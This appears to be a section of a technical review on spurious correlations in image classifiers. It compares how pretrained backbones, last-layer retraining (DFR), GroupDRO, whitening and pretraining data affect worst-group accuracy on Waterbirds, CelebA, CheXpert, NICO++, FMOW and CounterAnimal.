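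CelebA shows no consistent trend with size. The task is to classify wavy hair instead of blond hair, and the groups are men and women. Worst-group accuracy falls from 46.8% to 32.7% as LLaVA grows, rises from 37.2% to 72.2% as Gemma 3 grows, and goes from 63.4% to 27.8% to 66.0% across the three Qwen2.5-VL sizes. Rewording the question lowered the middle Qwen model's accuracy from 27.8% to 15.2%. No chat model matched an ERM classifier trained on the task, which reached 83.8%. Wavy hair is a subjective label, and a classifier trained on CelebA learns its annotators' standard, which a chat model has to guess.

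On Waterbirds, the trained ERM classifier has an equalized odds score of 66.5. Eight of the 12 chat models beat it when the question allows only two answers, and all 12 beat it when asked to describe the bird. DFR, which is also trained and uses a small group-balanced set, scores 97.8, slightly above the best chat model with either question.

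## Does a stronger backbone give better features or a better final classifier?

On Waterbirds, DFR depends on the background slightly less than the best chat model does, although it retrains only the last layer of an ordinary classifier. The earlier layers must therefore already compute most of what is needed to recognize a gull in a forest. A stronger backbone could raise worst-group accuracy (WGA) either by producing features that describe the bird better or by leading the last layer to give the bird more weight relative to the background.

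Fixing a poor final classifier takes far fewer resources than improving the features. DFR needs only a few hundred labeled images to retrain the classifier, while better features require a better backbone and usually more pretraining data.

### Better features help even when the last layer is skewed

Yang and colleagues write the probability of a class $y$ as a product of three factors, where $x_{\text{core}}$ is the core feature and $a$ is the spurious attribute:

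$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{P(x_{\text{core}}\mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})}\cdot\frac{P(a\mid y,x_{\text{core}})}{P(a\mid x_{\text{core}})}\cdot P(y)$$

The three factors are the evidence from the bird, the evidence from the background, and how common the class is. A better backbone makes the evidence from the bird more informative. Training the last layer on balanced groups, as DFR does, makes the other two factors the same for both classes.

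The Waterbirds training set has 3,498 landbirds and 56 waterbirds on land backgrounds, a ratio of about 62 to 1. If birds of one class look the same on both backgrounds, a last layer that fits this data as well as possible will correctly label a waterbird on land, such as a gull in a forest, only if the bird's appearance is more than 62 times as likely for a waterbird as for a landbird.

A made-up example shows how much this depends on the features. Suppose the backbone reduces each image to one number $x$, normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$ around +1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds. The skewed last layer then labels a waterbird on land correctly when $2x/\sigma^2>\ln 62\approx4.1$, while a balanced one does so when $x>0$.

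| Spread $\sigma$ | WGA, skewed last layer (%) | WGA, balanced last layer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (weaker backbone) | 49 | 92 |
| 0.5 (stronger backbone) | 83 | 98 |

Both backbones follow the same rule within each column, but the better features add 34 points under the skewed last layer and only about five under the balanced one. A large gain under ERM therefore doesn't prove that the last layer has learned to discount the background. The stronger backbone removes roughly two thirds of the worst-group errors in both columns.

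### ERM and GroupDRO learn similar features

Even the ResNet-50 that Kirichenko and colleagues trained without any minority images had learned the core feature, though it barely used it. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4%, but it reached 94% on birds against a plain grey background.

They found the same thing in networks without pretraining. Each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in its top half, and a harder object in its bottom half determined the class. The harder objects were other digits, clothes, or photographs of cars and trucks. When the top digit matched the class in every training image, the networks had a WGA of zero. But a new linear classifier fitted to the same features on group-balanced images reached a high WGA on the digit and clothing versions. On the car and truck version, the core feature was much harder to recover unless at least 1% of the training images broke the pattern.

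Izmailov and colleagues used this to compare the features of networks trained by different methods. They applied DFR to each network and compared the results. DFR fits the last layer to data in which the background doesn't predict the label, so any differences that remain should come from the features.

The table shows their results for a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds. For GroupDRO, they searched for the settings with the best validation WGA and stopped training early, but they did not tune ERM at all.

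| Training method | WGA with its own last layer (%) | WGA after DFR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.8 | 91.1 |
| GroupDRO | 90.6 | 90.0 |

GroupDRO's 22-point lead over ERM disappears once the last layer of both networks is retrained on group-balanced data (DFR). Izmailov and colleagues also tried weighting the loss by group size or class size. Across six image and text datasets, no method beat ERM by more than one or two points after DFR.

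GroupDRO networks saved at the end of training often had poor WGA, and DFR recovered most of the lost accuracy, so the features had stayed good while the last layer got worse. DFR did not improve the best GroupDRO runs on Waterbirds, which suggests that their last layers were already close to the best possible for those features.

Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, also acts mostly on the last layer. On CelebA, a ResNet-50 trained without it had the lowest WGA of all the settings, about five points below the best, but the highest after DFR.

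Waterbirds is a weak test of training methods, though, because both networks started from the same ImageNet weights, which already contain most of the useful features.

### Backbones that never trained on the target data

Across the 78 backbones that Izmailov and colleagues fine-tuned, WGA after DFR rises with average accuracy. A ConvNeXt Large pretrained on ImageNet-21k and then on ImageNet-1k had the best score on both main datasets, 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA. On Waterbirds, its lead over the ResNet-50 shrinks from 20 points under ERM to six after DFR. DFR therefore closes most of the gap without a change of backbone, but the ConvNeXt's worst-group error is still only 2.8%, compared with 8.9% for the ResNet-50.

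On CelebA, the last layer matters far more than the backbone. With ERM, the best models all had worst-group accuracies between 40% and 51%, whereas Kirichenko and colleagues found that DFR raises even a ResNet-50 to 88.3%. The ConvNeXt Large scores four points higher, but the test set has 180 blond men, so the standard error of each score is about two points.

To test how much of this comes from fine-tuning, Izmailov and colleagues then froze the pretrained weights without fine-tuning them and fitted only a DFR layer.

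| Backbone | Pretraining dataset | Target dataset | WGA, DFR on the original weights (%) | WGA, DFR after fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1k | Waterbirds | 88.2 | 92.9 |
| ConvNeXt Large | ImageNet-21k | Waterbirds | 94.0 | 94.3 |
| ConvNeXt XLarge | ImageNet-21k | CelebA | 88.3 | – |

The ResNet-50's 92.9% and the 91.1% above come from separate experiments, so differences of about two points between such scores mean little. Fine-tuning helps the ResNet-50 somewhat and the ConvNeXt Large hardly at all. The frozen ConvNeXt Large beats a ResNet-50 fine-tuned with GroupDRO, which reaches 91%. Because ImageNet-21k includes many of the bird species in Waterbirds, Izmailov and colleagues advise against using Waterbirds as the main test of how well a method learns features.

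Further training on ImageNet-1k's labels may matter more here than fine-tuning on birds. The ConvNeXt Large with this extra training reached 97.2% after fine-tuning, three points higher than the one without it.

Results on CelebA depend more on training with the target data. The frozen ConvNeXt XLarge scores about four points below the best fine-tuned network, and fine-tuning improved the DFR score of every backbone that Izmailov and colleagues tried.

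They also fitted a linear classifier to predict the spurious attribute instead of the class. On CelebA, fine-tuning made gender harder to predict from the features of many networks. On Waterbirds, the background was about as easy to predict after fine-tuning as before, so the features of networks with high WGA on this dataset still encode the background.

### Do pretrained features explain the gain?

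Ghosal and Li reached an apparently opposite conclusion. They froze six backbones pretrained on ImageNet-21k, trained a linear probe on each, and compared the probes with fully fine-tuned versions of the same networks. The table gives accuracy on Waterbirds in percent.

| Backbone | Probe, worst group in training | Probe, WGA on test images | Fine-tuned, WGA on test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 80.3 | 68.3 | 89.3 |
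| ViT-S/16 | 39.3 | 35.9 | 85.5 |
| ViT-Ti/16 | 13.2 | 0.1 | 71.7 |
| BiT R50x3 | 100 | 68.3 | 80.5 |
| BiT R101x1 | 98.2 | 64.9 | 77.5 |
| BiT R50x1 | 98.0 | 62.1 | 75.1 |

Fine-tuning adds 12 to 13 points for the BiTs and 21 to 72 points for the ViTs. Ghosal and Li conclude that strong pretrained features alone don't account for the ViTs' robustness. They credit the models' ability to generalize, during fine-tuning, from the few images that break the correlation.

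Their probes were trained on the ordinary Waterbirds training set, however, whereas Izmailov and colleagues trained theirs on balanced groups. A probe trained on balanced groups tests whether the features contain enough information about the bird. A probe trained on the ordinary, skewed set tests whether ordinary training uses that information, so a backbone can do well on the first test and badly on the second.

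The training scores suggest that the probes fail for two different reasons, neither of which shows that the features lack information about the bird. The ViT-Ti produces only 192 features per image, and its probe gets 87% of the worst group wrong even in training. With so few features, the probe can't fit every image, and 56 waterbirds on land barely affect the average loss. The BiTs produce at least 2,048 features, enough to fit nearly every training image, so their probes can memorize the exceptions without learning to recognize them in new images. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues describe this mechanism in a simplified model.

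Ghosal and Li's other evidence can't settle the question either. They cut the training set to 480 images, five of which showed a waterbird on land, and fine-tuned again. WGA fell from 82.5% to 60.6% for DeiT-III Base and from 80.5% to 52.2% for BiT R50x3. The transformer does learn more from a few exceptions, but good pretrained features would also make those exceptions more useful.

A direct test keeps the features frozen and changes only the data used to train the probe. Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023) ran this test on three backbones in *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*. They trained one probe on the skewed training set. They trained the other on four fifths of the test images, testing it on the remaining fifth. The two probes had about the same number of training images, but the second probe's images spread each class evenly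 over the two backgrounds.

| Frozen backbone | Pretraining | WGA, skewed probe (%) | WGA, probe without the correlation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 60.2 | 82.9 |
| RegNetY | SWAG, then ImageNet | 83.5 | 94.1 |
| ViT-B/14 | DINOv2 | 88.5 | 94.6 |

Removing the correlation adds 23 points for the ResNet-50 but only six for DINOv2. The skewed probe therefore understates every backbone, and the weak ones most, as in the invented example. The ResNet-50 still falls short of the 88.2% that Izmailov and colleagues measured on its original weights, likely in part because landbirds still outnumber waterbirds by 3.5 to 1 in this second training set.

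Ghosal and Li's conclusion that fine-tuning is necessary holds for a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21k, but some stronger pretraining makes fine-tuning nearly unnecessary on Waterbirds. An ordinary probe trained on skewed data with frozen DINOv2 features reaches 88.5% worst-group accuracy, about the same as Ghosal and Li's fully fine-tuned ViT-B. The large SWAG networks that Mehta and colleagues probed give similar results.

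Probe scores also depend on how researchers fit the probe. Mehta and colleagues chose the learning rate and weight decay by validation WGA and got 69.7% from a frozen ImageNet ResNet-50, nine points more than Darbinyan and colleagues, who did not penalize the weights. Darbinyan and colleagues warn that gradient descent with early stopping can find quite different classifiers.

### How far balancing closes the gap between backbones

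Several studies report WGA on Waterbirds for a weaker and a stronger backbone, each with both a skewed and a balanced last layer. The table lists these results. For Yang and colleagues, it uses the scores they got when they chose models with group labels. The error ratio is the worst-group error of the weaker backbone divided by that of the stronger one, so a ratio of 3 means the stronger backbone makes a third as many errors on the worst group.

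| Study | Weaker and stronger backbone | WGA, skewed (%) | WGA, balanced (%) | Error ratio, skewed | Error ratio, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izmailov and colleagues | ResNet-50, ConvNeXt Large | 68.8, 88.9 | 91.1, 97.2 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Darbinyan and colleagues | ResNet-50, DINOv2 ViT-B | 60.2, 88.5 | 82.9, 94.6 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Yang and colleagues | ViT-B on ImageNet-1k, on ImageNet-21k | 51.2, 69.9 | 80.4, 87.2 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
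| Yang and colleagues | ViT-B on ImageNet-1k, on SWAG | 51.2, 82.7 | 80.4, 87.5 | 2.8 | 1.6 |

Balancing shrinks every percentage-point gap by more than half. The error ratio hardly changes in the first three rows, so the stronger backbone has better features there. The gap in points shrinks mainly because both scores move closer to 100%.

SWAG is the exception. Under ERM, the SWAG ViT-B is 13 points ahead of the one pretrained on ImageNet-21k, but after DFR the two are nearly equal, at 87.5% and 87.2%. Pretraining on billions of Instagram images gave the network features that work better with a last layer trained by ERM, but DFR could not recover any more information about the birds from them.

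A newer method, from *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025), retrains only the last layer, without group labels, and almost closes the gap between the two ImageNet versions.

1. Fine-tune the network with ERM, freeze everything but the last layer, and set aside half of the validation images.
2. Train the last layer on those images to output an amount of evidence $e_k\ge0$ for each of the $K$ classes. The probability of class $k$ is $(e_k+1)/S$, where $S=\sum_k(e_k+1)$, and the uncertainty is $u=K/S$. A penalty discourages large amounts of evidence.
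3. Retrain the last layer on the same images, drawing equally from each class. Correctly classified images have weight 1 and misclassified ones have weight $u$. A second penalty keeps the new layer close to the one from step 2.

| Backbone | Pretraining dataset | WGA, ERM (%) | WGA, Evidential Alignment (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | ImageNet-1k | 49.4 | 86.4 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k | 69.9 | 86.8 |
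| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1k | 72.6 | 92.2 |

The two ViT-Bs differ by 20.5 points under ERM but by only 0.4 after Evidential Alignment. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the same two kinds of network still differ by about seven points after DFR. The first result alone would mean that the larger dataset improved only the last layer's use of the features, but the second doesn't fit that explanation. The ImageNet-21k version reaches about 87% in both studies, while the ImageNet-1k version reaches 80% with DFR and 86% with Evidential Alignment.

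The ERM scores may also come from other networks. Both ViT-B scores match those Yang and colleagues got when they chose models without group labels (their 51.2% for the ImageNet-1k version comes from choosing with group labels). The ResNet-50 score matches the one in *Just Train Twice*, so Ye and colleagues probably copied all three. If so, the table doesn't show the same network before and after the treatment.

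On Waterbirds, the method also nearly balances the groups without the group labels that DFR uses. The standard validation set has 467 landbirds on land, 466 landbirds on water, and 133 waterbirds on each background, so drawing equally from the two classes gives nearly equal groups. The weights for misclassified images can't explain much of the gain. $S$ is never smaller than $K$, so $u$ is at most 1 and a misclassified image never counts for more than a correctly classified one, although Ye and colleagues describe the weights as giving misclassified images extra weight.

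CelebA's validation images keep the correlation between hair color and gender, with 182 blond men and 2,874 blond women. Evidential Alignment with a ResNet-50 reaches 84.4% worst-group accuracy on CelebA, four points below DFR but far above ERM.

The amount of held-out data also matters. The ResNet-50 reached 83.0% with a tenth of the Waterbirds validation set, about 120 images, and 92.2% with half of it.

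### The scale of the features

Two backbones can contain the same information and still lead an ordinary last layer to different classifiers, because the scale of a feature affects how easily the classifier can use it. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* works out why. Linear probes usually carry a penalty on large weights. If a feature varies a lot between images, a small weight is enough to change the score, so using it is cheap. Let $\lambda_j$ be the variance of the features along direction $j$ and $v_j$ the probe's weight on that direction after rescaling it to unit variance. The penalty, with strength $\tau$, is then

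$$\tau\sum_j\frac{v_j^2}{\lambda_j}$$

If the background accounts for more of the variation than the bird does, the penalty favors using the background. Whitening gives every direction the same variance, so the penalty applies equally to all of them. Whitening needs no group labels and adds no information.

The analysis applies whitening to a version of the simplified model with core, spurious and noise inputs, where the spurious input has a larger scale. In one setting, the spurious attribute matches the label in 90% of images and the spurious input is five times as large as the core input. The formula for a whitened probe then gives a weight of about 0.97 on the core input and 0.004 on the spurious input. A probe without whitening relies much more on the spurious input and uses the noise inputs to fit the images where the spurious attribute doesn't match the label.

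The experiment on real images used a class-balanced probe on the features of a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on Waterbirds. Whitening the features raised WGA by an average of 13.5 points over ten runs. Standardization, which rescales each feature separately but leaves the features correlated, lowered it by about ten points. Whitening also helped on CelebA, and it raised WGA on both datasets for a ViT-B/16 pretrained with DINO.

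Some of a backbone's apparent advantage under ERM could therefore come from a more convenient feature scale. This may be true of the SWAG ViT-B, whose advantage over the ImageNet-21k network disappears after DFR, but nobody has compared the two networks after whitening.

Darbinyan and colleagues found that backbones also differ in how they mix bird and background. They measured how strongly each feature responds to pixels inside the bird's outline compared with pixels outside it. Keeping only the 100 most bird-related of the ResNet-50's 2,048 features raised the skewed probe's WGA from 60.2% to 67.7%. The same selection lowered DINOv2's WGA from 88.5% to 79.8%, because few of its features respond only to the bird or only to the background.

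A linear transformation could still separate bird from background information in DINOv2. Darbinyan and colleagues used group labels to train one that sorts the information into a part that predicts the bird, a part that predicts the background and a remainder. A probe trained on the skewed data using only the bird part reached 93.5% for DINOv2, about one point below the probe trained on data without the correlation. The ResNet-50 reached 78.7%.

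They were surprised that the ResNet-50 also gained six points when the probe used all three parts, since the transformation adds no information to the features. They suggest that the transformation may have accidentally removed some of the background. Another explanation, based on the whitening analysis, is that any transformation that changes the scale of the features can change which classifier the probe learns.

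Whitening also improved DFR on Waterbirds, so a DFR score can understate what the features contain. That experiment used the split with only 13 validation images of waterbirds on land, which left DFR with 52 images to fit more than 2,000 weights. With so few images, the result depends heavily on the regularization penalty. On CelebA, where DFR had 182 images per group, whitening made no significant difference.

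## When do the gains carry over to other datasets?

The backbones with the best results on Waterbirds may have done well partly because many of its bird species are classes in ImageNet-21k. This overlap probably helped a frozen ConvNeXt Large reach 94%, which led Izmailov and colleagues to advise against using Waterbirds as the main test of feature learning.

Shared class labels don't fully explain the gains, since the SWAG ViT-B was pretrained on Instagram hashtags and still beat the ImageNet-21k version under ERM. But some hashtags also name birds, and Instagram has many bird photographs, so a fairer test would use datasets whose images or groups look less like the pretraining data.

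### Everyday objects and chest X-rays

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned their 11 pretrained networks on two such datasets. NICO++ has 60 object classes, each in up to six kinds of surroundings. CheXpert contains chest X-rays, and the task is to predict whether a patient has any pathology. Each CheXpert group is one of the two classes within one of six patient categories.

The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, with group labels for model selection.

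| Backbone | Pretraining dataset | NICO++, ERM | NICO++, DFR | CheXpert, ERM | CheXpert, DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | ImageNet-1k | 20.0 | 0.0 | 40.4 | 70.1 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k | 48.0 | 18.0 | 47.5 | 69.1 |
| ViT-B | SWAG | 50.0 | 34.0 | 48.7 | 72.5 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1k | 25.0 | 20.0 | 59.2 | 72.2 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-21k | 40.0 | 40.0 | 51.4 | 70.0 |

On NICO++, larger pretraining datasets raise the ViT-B's worst-group accuracy by 30 points under ERM, about as much as on Waterbirds, but the size of this gain is uncertain. When Yang and colleagues chose models without group labels, the three ViT-B scores were 33.3%, 50.0% and 50.0%. The test set has about 49 images per group on average, and the worst-group score is the lowest of up to 360 noisy group scores. At 50% accuracy, the score for a group of 25 images has a standard error of ten points.

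On CheXpert, the same change of pretraining data adds only eight points. The ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet-1k has the highest score, 59.2%, and pretraining it on a larger dataset lowers the score. The 59.2% is suspicious because Yang and colleagues report an average of only 41.7% for an ImageNet-1k ResNet-50 in their main benchmark, over three runs with a standard deviation of 3.4 points. With that average, the ResNet-50 would rank below the ViT-Bs pretrained on ImageNet-21k and SWAG. The CheXpert results are therefore weak evidence that a small convolutional network is best for X-rays, but they show that web-scale pretraining brings no large gain there.

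The last layer matters much more on CheXpert. Under ERM, the 11 networks have worst-group accuracies between 40.4% and 59.2%. After DFR, all of them score between 68.8% and 74.8%. The patient categories are almost uncorrelated with the label, but about 90% of the training images belong to one class. A classifier that strongly favors the common class will do badly on some group in the rare class, and rebalancing the last layer fixes that with almost any backbone.

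DFR instead lowers most scores on NICO++. The validation set has only about 24 images per group, so a group-balanced subset is very small. Some NICO++ groups also have no training images, and reweighting the training data cannot add any.

Yang and colleagues found the same split when they sorted their 12 datasets by dominant problem and measured how much balanced training of the classifier alone improved WGA over ERM. It raised WGA by 8.1 points on datasets with spurious correlations and 11.9 on those with class imbalance, but lowered it by 0.4 points where the test set contained unseen surroundings or subtypes. Pretraining seems to help most in that last case.

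### Satellite images and collapsed lungs

Satellite photographs in FMOW look very different from the pictures in ImageNet or on Instagram, so a backbone pretrained on those pictures can't benefit from having already been trained on the classes. Africa and Oceania, the smallest of FMOW's five regional groups, have about 1,600 training images each, compared with nearly 35,000 for Europe.

Stronger backbones still help. Izmailov and colleagues measured a WGA of 31.4% for a ResNet-50 trained with ERM and 41.6% after DFR. With a ConvNeXt Small pretrained on ImageNet-21k, DFR reached 50.6%, compared with 47.6% for the best earlier result on the dataset's public leaderboard. Part of DFR's gain comes from using validation images that, unlike the training images, date from the same years as the test images. But the ResNet-50 with DFR also used these images, so the nine-point gap between the two backbones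 most likely comes from better features.

Izmailov and colleagues' second dataset far from ordinary photographs is CXR-14, the chest X-rays in which a drain can indicate a collapsed lung. The worst group is usually patients with a collapsed lung but no drain. Because only about 5% of the training images show a collapsed lung, the researchers score models by AUC, the probability that a random sick patient gets a higher score than a random healthy one. They take the lower of the AUCs for patients with and without a drain.

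A DenseNet-121 pretrained on ImageNet-1k had a worst-group AUC of 68.8% with ERM and 71.6% after retraining the last layer. The data has no healthy patients with drains, so the groups can't be balanced, and Izmailov and colleagues fitted the new layer on all the validation images.

On both datasets, as on CelebA, fine-tuning improved the features of every backbone tested. Better pretraining gives a useful starting point on satellite images and X-rays, but the models still need training on those images.

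### What pretraining can and can't fix

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, suggest as a rule of thumb that pretraining helps with extrapolation but not with bias, which would explain why the gains vary so much. A model has to extrapolate if, for example, it was trained only on daytime photographs and is tested on ones taken at night. Bias in the training data can make a model fail even when the test images contain nothing new, for example if 90% of the cats it was trained on were indoors and 90% of the dogs outdoors. The paper calls a shift in-support if the training distribution could plausibly have produced every test image, and out-of-support otherwise.

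They derive the rule from logistic regression, a linear classifier trained by gradient descent. The gradient of its loss is always a weighted sum of the training inputs. Training can therefore change the weights only along directions in which the training inputs vary, a subspace $W$. If the loss has a minimum, gradient descent ends at

$$\hat w = w^*+\mathrm{proj}_{W^\perp}(w_{\text{init}})$$

Here $w^*$ depends only on the training data, and the second term is the part of the starting weights perpendicular to $W$, which training does not change. Pretraining sets $w_{\text{init}}$, so it affects predictions only for inputs that lie partly outside $W$.

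In an invented waterbirds example, each image has two numbers, $b$ for the bird and $s$ for the scenery, each +1 for water and −1 for land, and the model scores it as $w_b b + w_s s$. If the scenery matches the bird in every training image, then $b=s$, and every gradient step changes both weights by the same amount, so $w_b-w_s$ keeps its starting value. A gull in a forest has $b=+1$ and $s=-1$, so its score is $w_b-w_s$, and pretraining alone determines whether the model classifies it correctly. Once some training images break the pattern, the data determine both weights, and the starting weights no longer matter.

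The theorem applies only loosely to real networks. The loss has no minimum if the classifier can fit every training label, as large fine-tuned networks do. The theorem also assumes fixed inputs, but different backbones start with different features, so one with better features for birds gives the last layer a different problem to solve.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the rule on modified versions of ImageNet. They trained a ViT-B/32 from scratch to fit a trend between ordinary and shifted accuracy, then measured the effective robustness of fine-tuned CLIP and supervised ViT-B/32 models.

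| Change to the images | Type | Effective robustness of pretrained models |
|---|---|---|
| Color tint that matches the class in training but not in testing | In-support | Close to zero |
| Common classes become rare and rare ones common | In-support | Close to zero |
| Random color tint, absent from training | Out-of-support | Substantial |
| Images turned upside down, absent from training | Out-of-support | Substantial |

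Three ways of fine-tuning gave the same pattern, including fitting a linear probe first, which others recommend for protecting pretrained features.

For natural shifts, they evaluated 55 pretrained models on a re-collected ImageNet test set and on sketches of ImageNet classes. The highest effective robustness on the re-collected set was 1.8 points, even though the largest model had a billion parameters and was pretrained on 2 billion pairs. Some models had much higher effective robustness on the sketches. They then split the sketches into those that could pass for ImageNet photographs and those that could not, and found much greater effective robustness on the second group. The first group has only 162 images, though, so the natural evidence is weaker than the synthetic evidence.

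### Blond hair and a set of 64 pictures

CelebA fits the rule well. All four of its groups appear in training, and even the smallest, blond men, has 1,387 images, so test images of blond men resemble ones the model was trained on. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP ViT-B/32 on the blond-hair task and found that it had very little effective robustness relative to models trained from scratch.

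They then fine-tuned the same network on 64 images. Half were CelebA photographs of women, and the other half were copies edited with software to make blond hair another color or the reverse. Hair color was the only thing that differed systematically between the classes. This model had high average accuracy and high effective robustness, although it had seen no men in fine-tuning. Networks trained from scratch on edited images were also robust but needed many more examples to approach the same accuracy.

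So pretraining helped here only after someone had removed the bias. A simpler set of 64 unedited photos of women, half of them blond, also worked, though less well.

On FMOW, which combines both problems, pretraining and DFR each gave a ResNet-50 some effective robustness, and using both gave the most. The two methods corrected errors on largely different test images, which suggests that pretraining helped with the later years and DFR with the neglected regions.

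The large gains on Waterbirds don't contradict this rule, because the rule is about effective robustness. A backbone can raise WGA by 20 points while staying on the trend, as the four sizes of DINOv2 did. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues strengthened their tint bias until 90% of the images had the tint of their class, pretrained models did gain some effective robustness. They suggest that images without the matching tint had become so rare that the shift was almost out-of-support. The same is arguably true of Waterbirds, whose training set has 56 waterbirds on land.

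### When exceptions are scarce

If pretraining helps a model generalize from a few exceptions, the number of exceptions should matter. Ghosal and Li removed increasing shares of the waterbirds on land from the training set and kept all other images. Both a ViT-S/16 and a BiT R50x1, pretrained on ImageNet-21k, got steadily worse. With 90% of these images removed, leaving about five, BiT was close to random guessing on the worst group. The ViT did better at every step but also lost much of its accuracy.

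The full results of their experiment with smaller training sets, which shrinks all the groups in proportion, add a useful detail.

| Training images | Waterbirds on land | DeiT-III Base, average (%) | DeiT-III Base, WGA (%) | BiT R50x3, average (%) | BiT R50x3, WGA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,795 | 56 | 95.7 | 82.5 | 94.9 | 80.5 |
| 1,199 | 13 | 87.6 | 71.7 | 91.0 | 62.1 |
| 480 | 5 | 86.0 | 60.6 | 85.8 | 52.2 |

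From the second row to the third, the transformer's average accuracy falls by less than two points, but its WGA falls by 11 points. The share of exceptions to the correlation hardly changes, so a 95% correlation is much more harmful in a small dataset than in a large one. Someone with a few hundred labeled images of a rare condition should expect a strong backbone to help less than the standard Waterbirds scores suggest.

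### Biases that come with the backbone

In the formula above, training leaves the starting weights unchanged in directions the new data don't cover. This preserves biases from pretraining as well as useful knowledge. To test this, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, planted a bias in ImageNet by adding a small yellow square to some of the dog pictures. They pretrained a ResNet-18 on the modified dataset and adapted it to other datasets in which the square never appeared. They then measured how often adding the square to a correctly classified test image made the prediction wrong.

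The planted bias carried over to every target dataset tested. It was strongest when only the last layer was trained on a frozen backbone, and weaker but still present after full fine-tuning. Marking a small share of images was enough to transfer the bias, and marking more did not consistently strengthen it.

They also tried to remove the bias by adding the square equally often to images of every class in the target dataset. This worked with full fine-tuning but only partly with a frozen backbone. Linear probes on SWAG and DINOv2 features also use a frozen backbone, so despite their high scores on Waterbirds, they may have biases that Waterbirds doesn't test.

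The same thing happened with natural features. In one experiment, Salman and colleagues pretrained a network on photographs where dogs, but not cats, always appeared with people. After fine-tuning on pictures without any people, the network was still more likely to answer "dog" when a person was present. In another, they trained a network to tell old faces from young ones on a subset of CelebA where most old people were men. After they retrained its last layer on faces balanced by gender and age, it still associated men with old age.

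Ordinary ImageNet weights contain spurious correlations even when nobody has tampered with them. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 were highly sensitive to a yellow circle pasted onto the image, whereas networks trained only on CIFAR-10 were not. The circle resembles a tennis ball, and CIFAR-10 has no tennis balls. A hospital or factory that uses a pretrained backbone can therefore inherit a spurious correlation that no check of its own training data would reveal.

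### Animals in unusual places

The standard test of such inherited associations in CLIP is CounterAnimal, which *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* introduced in 2024. According to *SwordBench* (2026), it contains photographs of 45 kinds of animal from the nature app iNaturalist, divided into those with common backgrounds and those with uncommon ones, such as a polar bear on grass. CLIP models do worse on the uncommon set.

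It is less clear that the background causes the drop. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, point out that the split into easy and hard images is based on CLIP's accuracy. Images that one CLIP model classifies poorly may be hard for several reasons, and other CLIP models are likely to share its weaknesses. This selection may also partly explain why ImageNet models lost less accuracy than CLIP models on the hard set.

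To find the causes, Agarwal and colleagues developed a method that shows which parts of an image a prediction depends on.

1. Divide the image's patches into clusters with similar features.
2. Block the model's attention to one cluster at a time, in every layer, and record how much the match between image and predicted class drops.
3. Build a map that weights each cluster by its drop, and compare the map with the outline of the animal.
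4. If the map mostly covers the scenery, count a wrong prediction as background-driven.

A CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy images in CounterAnimal and 46.6% of the hard ones. The background caused 6.2% of the errors on the easy images and 7.3% on the hard ones, or about 2.0% and 3.4% of the images in each set. It therefore accounts for roughly 1.4 points of the 14.5-point difference in error rate. About 60% of the errors on CounterAnimal were confusions between similar classes, such as a jaguar labeled as a cheetah. Pose, viewpoint and the size of the animal in the image also differed between the two sets.

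These figures probably understate the role of the background. A model may rely mostly on the spotted coat and still choose "cheetah" over "jaguar" because of the grassland behind the animal. The map would then highlight the animal, and the error would count as a confusion between similar classes.

*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) supports the same doubt with a different method, isolating the animal with a segmentation mask before classifying it. Every CLIP model had a gap of more than five points between the two sets. The gap hardly changed after masking for a ViT-L/14 (about ten points) and a ViT-H/14 (about six), so the background can't be the main cause, at least for these models.

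Agarwal and colleagues built a dataset, COVAR, to change one thing at a time. They took 50 images from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 backgrounds. Further versions change the scale, viewpoint, position, rotation or crop, bringing the total to 396,000 images. New backgrounds alone lowered the CLIP ViT-B/16's accuracy by an average of 24 points. Accuracy barely changed for some classes but fell by more than 50 points for others. Backgrounds can therefore greatly affect CLIP's accuracy, although some of the loss may come from flaws in the edited images.

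There is also some evidence from ImageNet that size helps. *From What to How* (2025) found that larger CLIP models were consistently better at separating real images of a class from misleading ones that merely contain something associated with it.

### Which datasets give similar answers?

Results on one dataset would be easier to apply to another if we knew which datasets pose similar problems. Bell and colleagues propose a measure for this. They train one model with ERM and another with each image weighted inversely to the size of its group. They then compare how well the two models explain the labels of the worst group's test images:

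$$K=\log\frac{P(Y_{\text{worst}}\mid X_{\text{worst}},M_{\text{reweighted}})}{P(Y_{\text{worst}}\mid X_{\text{worst}},M_{\text{ERM}})}$$

A high $K$ means that reweighting the groups helps the worst group a lot, which Bell and colleagues interpret as difficulty caused by the spurious correlation. Consistent with this, $K$ rises on Waterbirds as they strengthen the correlation and falls when they hide the backgrounds behind noise. Citybirds, their copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural scenes, has the same $K$ as the original.

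The next table compares $K$ with the normalized mutual information between label and attribute (values from Yang and colleagues). It also compares $K$ with the ViT-B's gain in WGA under ERM when SWAG pretraining replaces ImageNet-1k pretraining.

| Dataset | $K$ | Mutual information | Gain from SWAG (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 0.11 | – |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | below 0.001 | 8.3 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 0.67 | 31.5 |
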